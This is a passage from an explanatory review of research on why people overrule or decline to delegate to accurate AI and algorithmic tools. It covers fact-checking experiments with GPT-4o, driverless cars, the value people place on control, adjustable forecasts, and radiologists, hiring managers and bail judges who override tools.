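The shortfall could still come from either mistake. To separate them, the researchers ran a second stage in September 2024 that measured how reliable participants' own information was. Another 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements. In one arrangement, they saw no AI probability for individual statements and knew only that about 65% of all statements were true, so their answers reflected their own information. If 75% of the statements they rated as 90% likely to be true were true, their evidence on those statements justified a probability of 75%, and they had overrated it.

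In another condition, participants saw the AI's probability for each statement. The researchers estimated how much participants' answers depended on their own evidence and how much on the AI's probability, and compared both with what the rules of probability require. Nobody judged the same statement twice, so the researchers inferred the strength of a participant's evidence from where their answer ranked among answers to statements with similar AI probabilities.

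Most participants made a mistake like Anna's, responding far too strongly to their own evidence. Their response to the AI was close to correct, though slightly too weak. The researchers calculated that correcting only the response to the AI would raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while correcting only the response to their own evidence would raise it by 1.7. Correcting everything would raise it by 2.2.

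A simpler model makes the difference easier to see. Leaving aside the base rate of true statements, it treats the odds in a person's final answer as

final odds = (AI's odds)^b × (own odds)^c,

where b and c both equal 1 for someone who correctly combines two independent sources. For the fact-checkers, b was 0.8 and c was 1.6. Suppose the AI's odds are 4 to 1 that a statement is true and the person's own evidence is 5 to 2 that it is false, so that her own odds are 0.4. The correct final odds are 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, a probability of 62%, and she should answer "true". With the fact-checkers' weights the odds are about 0.70, or 41%, and she answers "false". If she corrected only b, she would reach 48% and still be wrong. If she corrected only c, she would reach 55% and answer "true".

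Participants' raw answers also point to overconfidence. In the first stage, 16% of the statements they rated certainly true were false, and 29% of those they rated certainly false were true.

The researchers also estimated how many mistakes came from combining the evidence badly. They built a statistical classifier that used only the AI's probabilities and the participants' own answers. It was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for participants across both stages who saw the AI's probabilities. The gap amounts to 7.7% of the participants' mistakes, which is a minimum because participants may have known things that their answers did not reveal. Still, overconfidence reduced accuracy mainly on statements where the AI was confident, and many of the other mistakes probably came from statements that neither the person nor GPT-4o knew much about.

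### Assumptions and a conflicting result

The split between the two mistakes depends on several assumptions. The researchers reduce each person's evidence about a statement to a single number, and assume that seeing the AI's probability changes this evidence only by changing how much effort the person makes. They measured effort by time spent, clicks on the search link and participants' own reports of using other sources. If people who saw a confident AI spent as long as before but read less carefully, these measures would miss it. The researchers also assume that everyone combines evidence by the same rule, so the average could hide a minority who badly distrusted the AI. They did not preregister this part of the analysis.

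An earlier experiment with radiologists, by Agarwal, Moehring and two colleagues (2023), found the opposite. In the same simple model, the radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight (b = 0.26) and were not overconfident in their own readings (c = 0.87). In the example with the disputed statement, these weights give final odds of about 0.65, or a probability of 39%, so someone using them would make the same wrong choice as the fact-checkers, but for a different reason.

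Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs may overestimate themselves but be more open to advice. Neither experiment tests this, and the two differ in task and method. Participants in online delegation experiments are more like the fact-checkers than the radiologists, so overconfidence is the better guess for them.

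### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

If people overrule a confident AI too often, an organisation can let the AI decide the cases where it is confident. The second stage compared this policy with four others. For the two policies that let the AI decide some statements, the measured accuracy combines the AI's known accuracy on those statements with participants' results on the others.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
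|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No AI probability for each statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | No AI probability for each statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions, based on the first-stage results, were all within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. Under the most accurate policy, the AI decided every statement to which it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%. This policy was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's probability and letting them decide everything. The AI's information was the same under both policies, so the gain came from preventing people from overruling the AI when it was confident. Since the AI decided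 a little over half of the statements, the gain on those statements was about five points. The policy also took less than half as much of people's time.

Under the policy with three probabilities, participants who saw a probability of 81% were right 78% of the time, but would have been right 81% of the time if they had always answered "true". Those who saw 24% were right 73% of the time, but would have been right 76% of the time if they had always answered "false".

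The most accurate policy beat letting the AI decide everything by 1.6 points, because people did better than the AI on statements where it was unsure. Showing people the AI's probability on those statements made no significant difference (74.9% against 74.7%), because a probability near 50% gives people little information. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the statements between the AI and people rather than having both work on the same one.

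When people had to decide every case themselves, however, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, so people can gain from an AI's advice even when they give it too little weight. Participants put in about a tenth less effort when they saw the probabilities, but the information more than made up for this, despite some economists' worry that precise AI advice reduces effort so much that withholding part of it would be better.

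A designer might try to offset the underweighting by exaggerating the AI's confidence. The researchers analysed one version in which the AI would display 100% whenever its real probability was at least 75%. They calculated that accuracy would be 74.7% if people kept believing the inflated numbers. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest disclosure.

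The predictions all assume that a person's accuracy depends only on how likely a statement is to be true given the AI's message, and not on its wording or on what else the AI might know. This assumption was slightly off, as people without AI probabilities did 1.6 points better than predicted. The statements the AI was confident about were probably also somewhat easier for people.

### A better AI

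GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation on 5,000 of the statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. They assumed, without running a new experiment, that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as participants in 2024 had responded to the same probability from GPT-4o.

With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 86.4% of the statements and had low confidence much less often than GPT-4o. The best policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people with GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Leaving the best cases to people improved on full automation by 2.3 percentage points with GPT-4o but by only 0.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol, because people are barely better than the AI on most of the statements still left to them.

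Overruling the AI out of overconfidence does more harm on average when the AI is better, even though people respond to each probability in the same way. If people saw the AI's probability and made every decision themselves, they would score 74.1% on these statements with GPT-4o, slightly higher than the 73.3% it would score alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they would score 83.0%, which is 3.4 points lower than the AI would score alone.

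These figures may understate the new model's lead. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found the database's own answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. But people who have used recent models may trust a confident answer more than participants did in 2024, and so overrule it less often than the calculation assumes.

### Driverless cars

Driving is a familiar example of people overrating themselves. In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, published in The MIT Press Reader, Jean-François Bonnefon argues that a driverless car slightly safer than the average driver would benefit anyone of average ability or below. But if only 2% of drivers think they are below average, only 2% will be interested in it.

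Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. Only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, and those who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car.

A driver who gives the median answer is acting consistently with her beliefs when she refuses the car. She thinks she has 34 accidents for every 100 that an average driver has, while the car would have 90. By her estimate, switching would multiply her risk by about 2.6. If she is actually an average driver, it would cut her risk by 10%.

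The first survey did not let people say they were worse than average, so a second asked 896 Americans what percentage of drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%. Half of all drivers cannot be in the safest quarter, so many respondents must have been wrong. Again, those who rated themselves more highly wanted the car to be safer.

That pattern does not show that overrating oneself causes the demand, because people who are anxious about accidents might both rate themselves as careful and insist on a safe car. The researchers therefore tested for a causal effect in an experiment with 1,925 people in May 2018. Half of them first read that most people overestimate themselves, with driving as an example. This lowered their average rating of their own safety from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also became willing to ride with a less safe human driver, but the safety they demanded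 from a self-driving car did not change significantly.

Overconfidence does not seem to fully explain why people avoid driverless cars. On average, participants in the experiment wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. The standard they set for the car was higher than even their inflated ratings of their own driving, so something else must have raised it, perhaps a dislike of machines or of having no control. All three studies asked about hypothetical rides, and people may answer differently when a real car is waiting and they can see its safety record.

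The delay could lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND Corporation estimate that introducing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, assuming people used them.

### When the system is known to be right 90% of the time

A person might fully believe that an AI is 90% accurate and still refuse to delegate to it because she believes she is even more accurate. Overconfidence can explain this refusal, but the error effect and low expectations of machines cannot.

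If using the AI costs nothing and she cares only about being right, she should keep a decision only when she expects to be right more than 90% of the time on cases like it. (The threshold is different for cases on which she knows the AI to be better or worse than usual.) An overall accuracy of 60% does not rule this out, since she may know some answers and guess the rest. But it limits how often it can happen. Suppose the decisions are yes-or-no, so that even guessing is right half the time. If she has a 90% chance of being right on a share k of her decisions and guesses the others, then

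0.9k + 0.5(1 − k) = 0.6,

which gives k = 0.25. She can have good grounds for keeping at most a quarter of her decisions. In the 2026 experiment with a 90%-accurate AI, participants kept 42.3%. To justify keeping that many yes-or-no decisions, a person would have to be right at least 67% of the time overall.

Feeling certain is also not a good enough reason to decide without the AI. When the fact-checkers were completely certain that a statement was true, they were right 84% of the time, and when they were certain that it was false, they were right 71% of the time. If they had judged only those statements themselves and delegated the rest to an AI that was right 90% of the time on every kind of statement, they would still have been less accurate on the ones they kept than the AI would have been. Someone who did this might see herself as delegating whenever she has any doubt.

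To change her mind, she would need to learn how often she is wrong when she feels sure. Even that may not persuade everyone, since most of the students who learned that the contrast detector had far outperformed them still chose to be paid for their own answers.

The fact-checkers were taking advice rather than delegating, so their results may not apply to delegation. An experimenter could measure how much of the reluctance to delegate comes from overconfidence by asking participants, before each choice, how likely they are to be right. Overconfident people would keep the decisions they think they have a more than 90% chance of getting right. If they also keep decisions they think they have only a 60% chance of getting right, they must want something besides the right answer.

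## Wanting to keep the decision

A person may keep a decision even when she expects to get it wrong four times in ten and expects an AI to get it wrong only one time in ten. She may enjoy deciding, in which case working out her own answer could satisfy her even if the AI's answer is the one used. She may want to influence the result, and then her answer has to affect it. Or she may mind a loss more when someone or something else caused it, which should make her most reluctant to delegate when she has a lot to lose. Each of these motives lowers the delegation rate, even among people who judge their own accuracy and the AI's correctly.

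### Paying to bet on oneself

Economists have run experiments without machines to measure what people will pay for control. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. An earlier draft (Owens et al., 2012) describes the design in detail. Participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, briefly saw ten logic questions that they would answer later and ten that their partner would answer. They estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. They then made ten choices between winning $20 if they got one of their own questions right and winning $20 if their partner got one of the partner's questions right. For each choice, the screen showed their estimates for the two questions, but not the questions themselves.

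Suppose a participant gives herself a 60% chance and her partner 65%, and then bets on herself. Her 60% may be much too high, but she is still turning down the bet she considers better. Asking for her estimates first separates overconfidence from her other reasons for betting on herself. Her attitude to risk doesn't explain the choice either, because both bets pay $20 or nothing.

Participants bet on themselves in 59.9% of 813 choices. They would have done so 56.3% of the time if they had always followed their own estimates, and 50% of the time if those estimates had also been accurate. Overconfidence explains about two thirds of the excess over 50%. The researchers attribute the rest to a control premium, the amount people will pay to keep control of their own payoff. The effect was clearest when the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other. People then bet on themselves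 65.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% if they had followed their estimates. When the estimates differed by more than 20 points, people almost always took the better bet.

The published paper reports a larger gap, 64.9% against 56.4%. In the draft, 64.9% was the rate in a separate group of 22 people who looked at the questions and chose without estimating any probabilities. People may pay less for control when they can see the odds, but the difference between the draft's groups could be due to chance.

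Most participants bet on themselves until doing so lowered their chance of winning by more than some limit, and then switched to their partner. The average limit was 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on how cautiously the researchers inferred it. On a $20 bet this is worth $0.62 to $1.19, or 8% to 15% of what participants could expect to earn. By the more cautious method, 45 of the 69 people with a consistent limit would give up no chance of winning to keep control, 18 would give up some (15 points on average), and 6 would give up some to avoid having control.

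Participants were paying for influence over their own winnings, or to avoid depending on a partner. They were not paying for the pleasure of answering, since everyone took the quiz whichever bets they chose. They also knew less about their partner than about themselves, so the partner might have seemed a riskier bet. When the researchers gave some participants more information about their partners, the average limit did not fall. But across all choices in the best-informed group, the effect of the premium nearly disappeared, because a few people repeatedly paid to avoid betting on themselves.

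The premium may be larger than these figures show. A common way to elicit beliefs is to let people win a prize either through their own performance or through a random draw. Someone who likes betting on herself can do so more often by overstating her chances. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports that, with one such method, the wish for control led participants to state beliefs about themselves that were 18% above their true beliefs. At least 68% of their apparent overconfidence was deliberate overstatement. Some of the overconfidence that researchers measure may therefore be a wish for control. Owens and colleagues used a method of this kind and acknowledge the problem. If their participants exaggerated as much, someone who reported a 60% chance really believed it was about 51%, and her premium was nine points larger than it seemed.

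### The value of a decision right

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) removed skill as a factor in their experiment. One participant, the principal, could choose a project for herself and another participant, the agent, or let the agent choose. Whoever decided also chose how much effort to put in, which set the project's probability of success. The principal stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the decision. At that level of effort, keeping control and delegating should have been equally attractive to her.

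Each option was a gamble with known probabilities and payoffs. The researchers later asked the same people to put a cash value on each gamble, without any right to decide. If principals had cared only about the money, the two values would have been equal. On average, they valued the gamble they got by delegating about a sixth more highly, so the right to decide must have made up the difference. Overconfidence cannot explain this, because success depended on a stated probability and not on ability. But the principal also decided what happened to the agent, so some of the difference may reflect a liking for power over another person, which people would not gain by refusing to use an AI.

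### From a premium to a threshold

The rule for when delegation pays needs only one more term to include the value of deciding. Let v be what a person would pay to make the decision herself. With p for her accuracy, q for the system's, c for the cost of using it, and G and L for the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one, she should delegate when

q − p > (c + v) / (G + L).

In the quiz experiment, a right answer won $20, a wrong one lost nothing, and betting on the partner was free. With the higher average premium of $1.19, delegating is worthwhile only if the partner's chance of being right is higher by at least 1.19 / 20, or about 6 percentage points. Someone who is right 55% of the time should therefore delegate to any system that is right more than 61% of the time. If she applies Bartling and colleagues' premium of a sixth to the value of her own bet, the threshold is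 about 64%.

A system that is right 90% of the time is 35 points more accurate than she is. Declining it costs her 0.35 × $20 = $7 on average, which is six to eleven times the average premium in the quiz experiment. The largest individual limit there was 47.5 points, so a few people may value control that much, but most do not. Overconfidence and a wish for control could together produce a refusal, though both would have to be substantial. Even with a premium of 6 points, she would refuse only if she believed she was right more than 84% of the time.

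This calculation assumes that the premium grows with the stakes. If the premium is a fixed sum, it matters much more in experiments that pay a few cents per decision. On a 20-cent decision, the 35 points are worth 7 cents, and someone who would pay $1.19 to decide should never delegate.

However, the average sacrifice in the quiz experiment was only about 2 to 4 cents per choice, rather than $1.19, because each choice had about a 1 in 30 chance of counting. The researchers paid only about one person in three for these bets, and only for one bet in ten. On a 20-cent decision that was certain to count, a sacrifice of 4 cents would justify a margin of 20 points, still well short of 35. The same 4 cents would justify declining the 90%-accurate system only if the stake were below about 11 cents. Owens and colleagues used a single stake, so we cannot tell from their results whether people respond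 to the prize on the screen or to the amount they can expect to lose.

### A small say in the result

People may feel that they have influenced a decision without keeping all of it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* tested this by letting some people adjust a statistical model's forecasts. Participants forecast high school students' percentile ranks on a math test from nine facts about each student. They knew that the model used the same facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, they chose between their own forecasts and the model's, and their bonus depended on the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. If they chose the model's, some had to use them unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

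| Experiment | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 288 people | None | 32% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 4.7 |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 |
| Online, 816 people | None | 47% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% | 5.0 |
| | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% | 2.6 |
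| | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% | 1.3 |

(In the laboratory, a further group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked, without having to choose.)

In both experiments, participants who could change the model's forecasts had smaller errors and earned more. They did better mainly because more of them used the model, since their changes did little to improve its forecasts. In the second round of a third experiment, with 818 people, those who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average. Those who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2, a difference that could be due to chance. People who could change its forecasts freely were off by 20.3, and those who used only their own forecasts were off by 24.5.

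These results could reflect a wish for some control or a belief that one can correct the model's mistakes. In an earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the researchers suggested that people dislike being unable to step in when they suspect the algorithm is wrong, which combines both explanations. The published version favours the wish for some control, mainly because the size of the permitted change mattered little. Even if people moved every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction, the average error would only fall from 17.5 to about 15.5, and either error earned the same 20 cents under the payment rule.

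People also stopped well short of the limit. Participants with a limit of 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5 on average, while those with a limit of 5 used only about half of it, and those with a limit of 2 about two thirds. This makes more sense if they wanted to take part in the forecast than if they were trying to fix it, since people who would move a forecast by 5 percentiles to fix it might be expected to use all of a smaller limit. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* similarly explains the popularity of adjustable forecasts as a wish to be an author of the result.

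Participants' belief that they could correct errors may still explain their choices. Each participant saw only one limit, and someone allowed to adjust forecasts by 2 percentiles may have expected to fix the bad ones without working out how little 2 percentiles would fix. In the third experiment, 30% of participants who could adjust the model in the first round chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not adjust it. A fixed taste for control does not predict this difference. Trying to improve the forecasts may have taught some people that they could not. However, participants who could not adjust the model also made no forecasts in the first round, so they had no feedback on how well they could do.

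An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling participants that earlier participants' changes had not made the model more accurate. People who want to correct the model's errors should then lose interest in making changes, while people who want a say should still value the option.

Neither motive is specific to machines. In a further experiment, about 2,000 people could use forecasts from either an algorithm or another person, with the same average error. Letting them adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used the algorithm's from 46% to 69%, and the share who used the person's from 21% to 41%.

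People can't make a small adjustment to a decision that is simply right or wrong. The closest equivalent is letting them overrule the system in a limited number of cases, which worked nearly as well in the laboratory. In the 2026 experiment where participants did not fully delegate to a 90%-accurate AI despite having full information about it, they could keep as many decisions as they liked. Someone who wanted only a small say could have kept two or three in twenty, but participants kept 42.3% on average.

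### Losses that someone else causes

Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, found that people avoided AI more when they stood to gain money than when they stood to lose it. If people particularly resent losses caused by a machine, the pattern should be the reverse. Participants could delegate a task to a human or an AI assistant. When good performance earned them money, they strongly preferred the human, even when the AI had outperformed the human on the task. When they instead started with a sum of money and lost some of it for poor performance, they delegated to both at similar rates. The result held for tasks of differing complexity and for different amounts of money. The researchers suggest that the prospect of a loss makes people more aware of their situation.

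*Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment that tested whether loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, could reduce algorithm aversion. The paper concludes that loss aversion seems to increase it.

Even without this conflict, a comparison between two assistants could not show how people feel about losses they did not cause themselves, since both assistants decide for them. Equal delegation rates could also mean that people delegated more to the AI or less to the human. A better test would compare how much people pay to avoid a loss caused by their own choice with how much they pay to avoid the same loss caused by the system's choice. Laboratory experiments also leave out blame and liability, which give professionals another reason to care who made the decision.

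### What people want to hand over

People are more willing to give up some decisions than others. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task an AI should do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area. On a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"), the average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Across all tasks, 15% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none".

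Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of these answers. Among otherwise similar answers, one more point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more automation. One more point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with only 0.08 points less, which fits the idea that people value doing some things themselves. How much a task affected a person's long-term well-being or identity made no detectable difference after controlling for trust and the other factors.

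Many participants wanted to share the work. When describing how the AI should do a task, they asked for help or collaboration in 66% of classifiable answers, asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48%, and asked for both in 26%. One participant wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues describe this as a preference for bounded autonomy, though participants explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or overrule in only 9% of answers.

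The survey recorded wishes about imagined systems, and participants lost nothing by refusing. It also gave them no information about the AI's accuracy, so someone who wanted to keep a task may have expected the AI to do it badly. Still, the answers suggest that people have more reasons against delegating a conversation about their distress than against delegating a flight booking. A laboratory question with a right answer seems more like the flight booking.

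### Is it a mistake to value deciding?

Someone who grows tomatoes at three times the shop price is not making a mistake if she likes growing them, and someone who declines a more accurate system may not be either if autonomy is one of her goals. She may be less accurate without being worse off, and a researcher who counts only her correct answers leaves out part of what she wanted. Owens and colleagues make a similar point about money. A loss caused by a false belief clearly leaves a person worse off, but a loss she accepts to keep control may not.

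This is a good objection to treating every refusal as an error, but it only excuses a refusal when deciding is worth more to the person than the money she loses by it. The gardener knows what tomatoes cost in the shop, but someone who thinks she is right 85% of the time when she is right 55% of the time doesn't know how much she loses by deciding for herself. She may believe that keeping a $20 decision costs her $1 when it costs her $7. If she would pay at most $2 to keep it, she is making a mistake by her own standards, even though she values deciding.

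A refusal to delegate does not prove a wish for control, because overconfidence can lead to the same choice. Owens and colleagues warn about the reverse error, in which researchers who infer beliefs from choices may mistake a wish for control for overconfidence.

A defender of autonomy could argue that bets on quiz questions show little about how much deciding matters in a person's own life. This argument does little to explain why people refuse to delegate in an online experiment, where many would probably be satisfied with a small say. But if people must delegate everything or nothing, someone who wants a small say may do best by refusing, and whoever designed the options is responsible for the lost accuracy.

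An experiment could decide between the two sides by telling participants both their own accuracy and the system's, and charging different prices for keeping the decision. People who knowingly value deciding should keep decisions until the price exceeds what they are willing to pay, while people who misjudged how much they lose by deciding themselves should start delegating once they believe the figures.

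In the share-price experiment by Filiz and colleagues, students came to delegate about twice as often while running totals showed them what they had lost by refusing. Those totals should not have weakened a settled preference for deciding, so at least some of the early refusals look like mistakes. But students may also have delegated more because forecasting had become less enjoyable by the fortieth round.

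## Professionals who override accurate tools

In most forecasting experiments, participants get the same information as the model, but professionals often have information the tool lacks. A radiologist can read why a doctor ordered the X-ray, a hiring manager can interview the applicant, and a bail judge may learn that a defendant has just started treatment for an addiction. Such facts can justify overriding the tool. Grove and Meehl complained in 1996 that nobody had separated justified overrides from careless ones. They had no good way to do it themselves, but economists have since found several.

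### How to tell whether an override was right

Comparing what happens after professionals override a tool with what happens after they follow it can mislead, because professionals tend to override in unusual cases. If a doctor overrides mostly for very ill patients, her patients will do worse after overrides even if every override was correct. A fair comparison would require knowing how the same patients would have done if she had followed the tool, which nobody observes.

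This problem can be serious in bail decisions, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial or keep him in jail. A released defendant may miss a court date or commit another crime, but the records can't show whether a jailed defendant would have done either. Overrides may also reflect a judge's strictness rather than a different view of who is risky.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, removed the effect of strictness by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. At that rate, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 70 people are on both lists, the judge has released 10 defendants whom the algorithm would have jailed, and jailed 10 whom it would have released. Her overrides were good if the 10 she released cause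 less trouble than the 10 she jailed would have, but nobody can directly observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

To estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the researchers compared judges. The court assigns defendants more or less at random, so all judges see a similar mix of people, but some release many more than others. Suppose that among the 80 lowest-scoring defendants in every 100, one judge releases 80% and 12% of those misbehave, while a more lenient judge releases 90% and 13% misbehave. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone in this group gives 14%, an estimate for the whole group, including those in jail. If 17% of the people released by the judge in question misbehave, her overrides have raised the rate by three percentage points.

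The result depends on extending that line correctly. Angelova and her co-authors tried several ways of extending it and got similar results. Without extending it, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant.

### Radiologists

An experiment can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by having professionals judge the same cases with and without the tool. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues did this with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; earlier version 2023). They read chest X-rays of past patients, estimated the probability of each abnormality, and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities,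 or both.

The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Before they began, radiologists read about its track record, saw 50 examples of its output, and had to answer questions about it correctly. Afterwards, only 16% thought it was inaccurate. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers counted one as present if five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%.

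Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, the AI gave the higher probability to the one with the abnormality 85% of the time. By this measure it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, most of whom would have agreed more closely with the specialists by copying it. Ideally combining the AI's probability with a radiologist's would have scored 88%, so the radiologists' probabilities did add some information.

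Seeing the clinical history brought radiologists' probability estimates 4.0% closer to the right answers, but seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve them. The predictions did influence radiologists, reducing the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

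Radiologists who give the AI's prediction too little weight still benefit from it, so underweighting cannot explain why the AI sometimes did harm. If a radiologist's estimate is 40% and the prediction should lower it to 20%, lowering it only to 35% is still an improvement. Her estimate can get worse only if she moves it too far or in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that radiologists did so because they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came largely from the same image.

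Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 40%, and the AI then reports 30%. Taken as independent evidence, 30% is three times the usual rate and makes the abnormality more likely. But the radiologist has already counted the shadow. If the AI usually gives about 50% for shadows like this one, its 30% suggests that this shadow is less worrying than most, and she should lower her estimate. If she overlooks this and gives the AI the low weight that radiologists typically gave it (0.26, where 1 is full weight), her odds become

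(0.4 / 0.6) × [(0.3 / 0.7) / (0.1 / 0.9)]^0.26 ≈ 0.95,

and her estimate rises to about 49%.

The radiologists' answers followed this pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Across the whole experiment, their answers were an average of 0.22 away from the right answer. That distance rose by 0.042 on average where overlooking the overlap should move people in the wrong direction, and fell by 0.095 where it should move them in the right direction without overshooting.

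Fear of liability, an explanation the researchers also considered, does not fit the data. It would make radiologists reluctant to rule anything out, so they would only revise their probabilities upwards, but they lowered them when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. They were also reading old cases, in which no patient could sue them. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

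About half of the radiologists (48%) did improve with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicts who improves. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the AI, which suggests that misjudging oneself plays some part here too. For most patients, the best policy was to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone, as with many statements in the fact-checking experiment.

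The specialists who set the reference standard could see the clinical history, which put the AI at a disadvantage because it could not. These specialists may also share blind spots with other radiologists. The AI dates from 2019, and radiologists would have less to add to a better one. But a radiologist who forgets that her judgment and the AI's prediction are based on the same image could misinterpret a newer AI's uncertain predictions in the same way.

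### Hiring managers

Researchers cannot observe how well a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, addressed this problem by comparing managers with one another. If managers overrule a test only when they know something relevant that the test does not measure, those who overrule it more should hire better people. If they hire worse people instead, some of the overrides must come from bias or error.

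The 15 firms in the study were filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of new workers left within 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so the firms cared a great deal about retention. An online test of skills, personality and responses to job scenarios rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could see the rating but did not have to follow it. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, and Hoffman and colleagues used this variation to estimate that the test increased the time new workers stayed by about 25%.

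They then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Each manager's count depends partly on who applies, so they divided it by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and number of jobs. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. She has passed over two greens for one yellow, making two exceptions. If she had hired both yellows, she would have passed over three greens for each, making the maximum of six. Her exception rate is therefore 2/6, or 33%. The average rate was 22%.

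After firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people. Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner, even compared with other managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Where firms recorded output per hour, the researchers found no evidence that exceptions led to higher output, so there was no sign that managers were giving up some length of service for more productive workers.

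The firms' records did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned down an offer would look as if she had overruled the test. The researchers tried to limit this problem by comparing managers who faced similar conditions. Their result is consistent with some exceptions being good, as long as the bad ones outweighed them. It does not show why managers made the bad ones. Some may have overrated their ability to judge applicants in an interview, and others may have hired people they liked.

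### Bail judges

According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang covers judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. For each defendant, a judge received a report with a recommendation and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for being arrested again. The report also listed facts that the algorithm did not use, including details of the charges and where the defendant lived.

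Judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with using the algorithm to release the same number of people. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues and had similar political affiliations, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm for defendants who looked similar on paper, and about as often as their colleagues did, so a court could not have identified them by counting overrides.

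To find out what these judges were doing differently, the researchers built a model that predicted judges' release decisions from the facts available to the original algorithm. If a judge's extra information is useful, her decisions should be better than the model's predictions of them. This was true of the better judges, whose extra information helped them. The other judges did worse than the model's predictions because their extra information misled them.

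The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also reacted to irrelevant news, jailing many more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This did not detectably change the misconduct rate. In a survey, they put more weight than the more accurate judges on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

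This is good evidence that an expert can sometimes spot a broken leg that a formula misses. It is also a warning to the other judges, who had much of the same information and presumably thought they were using it well.

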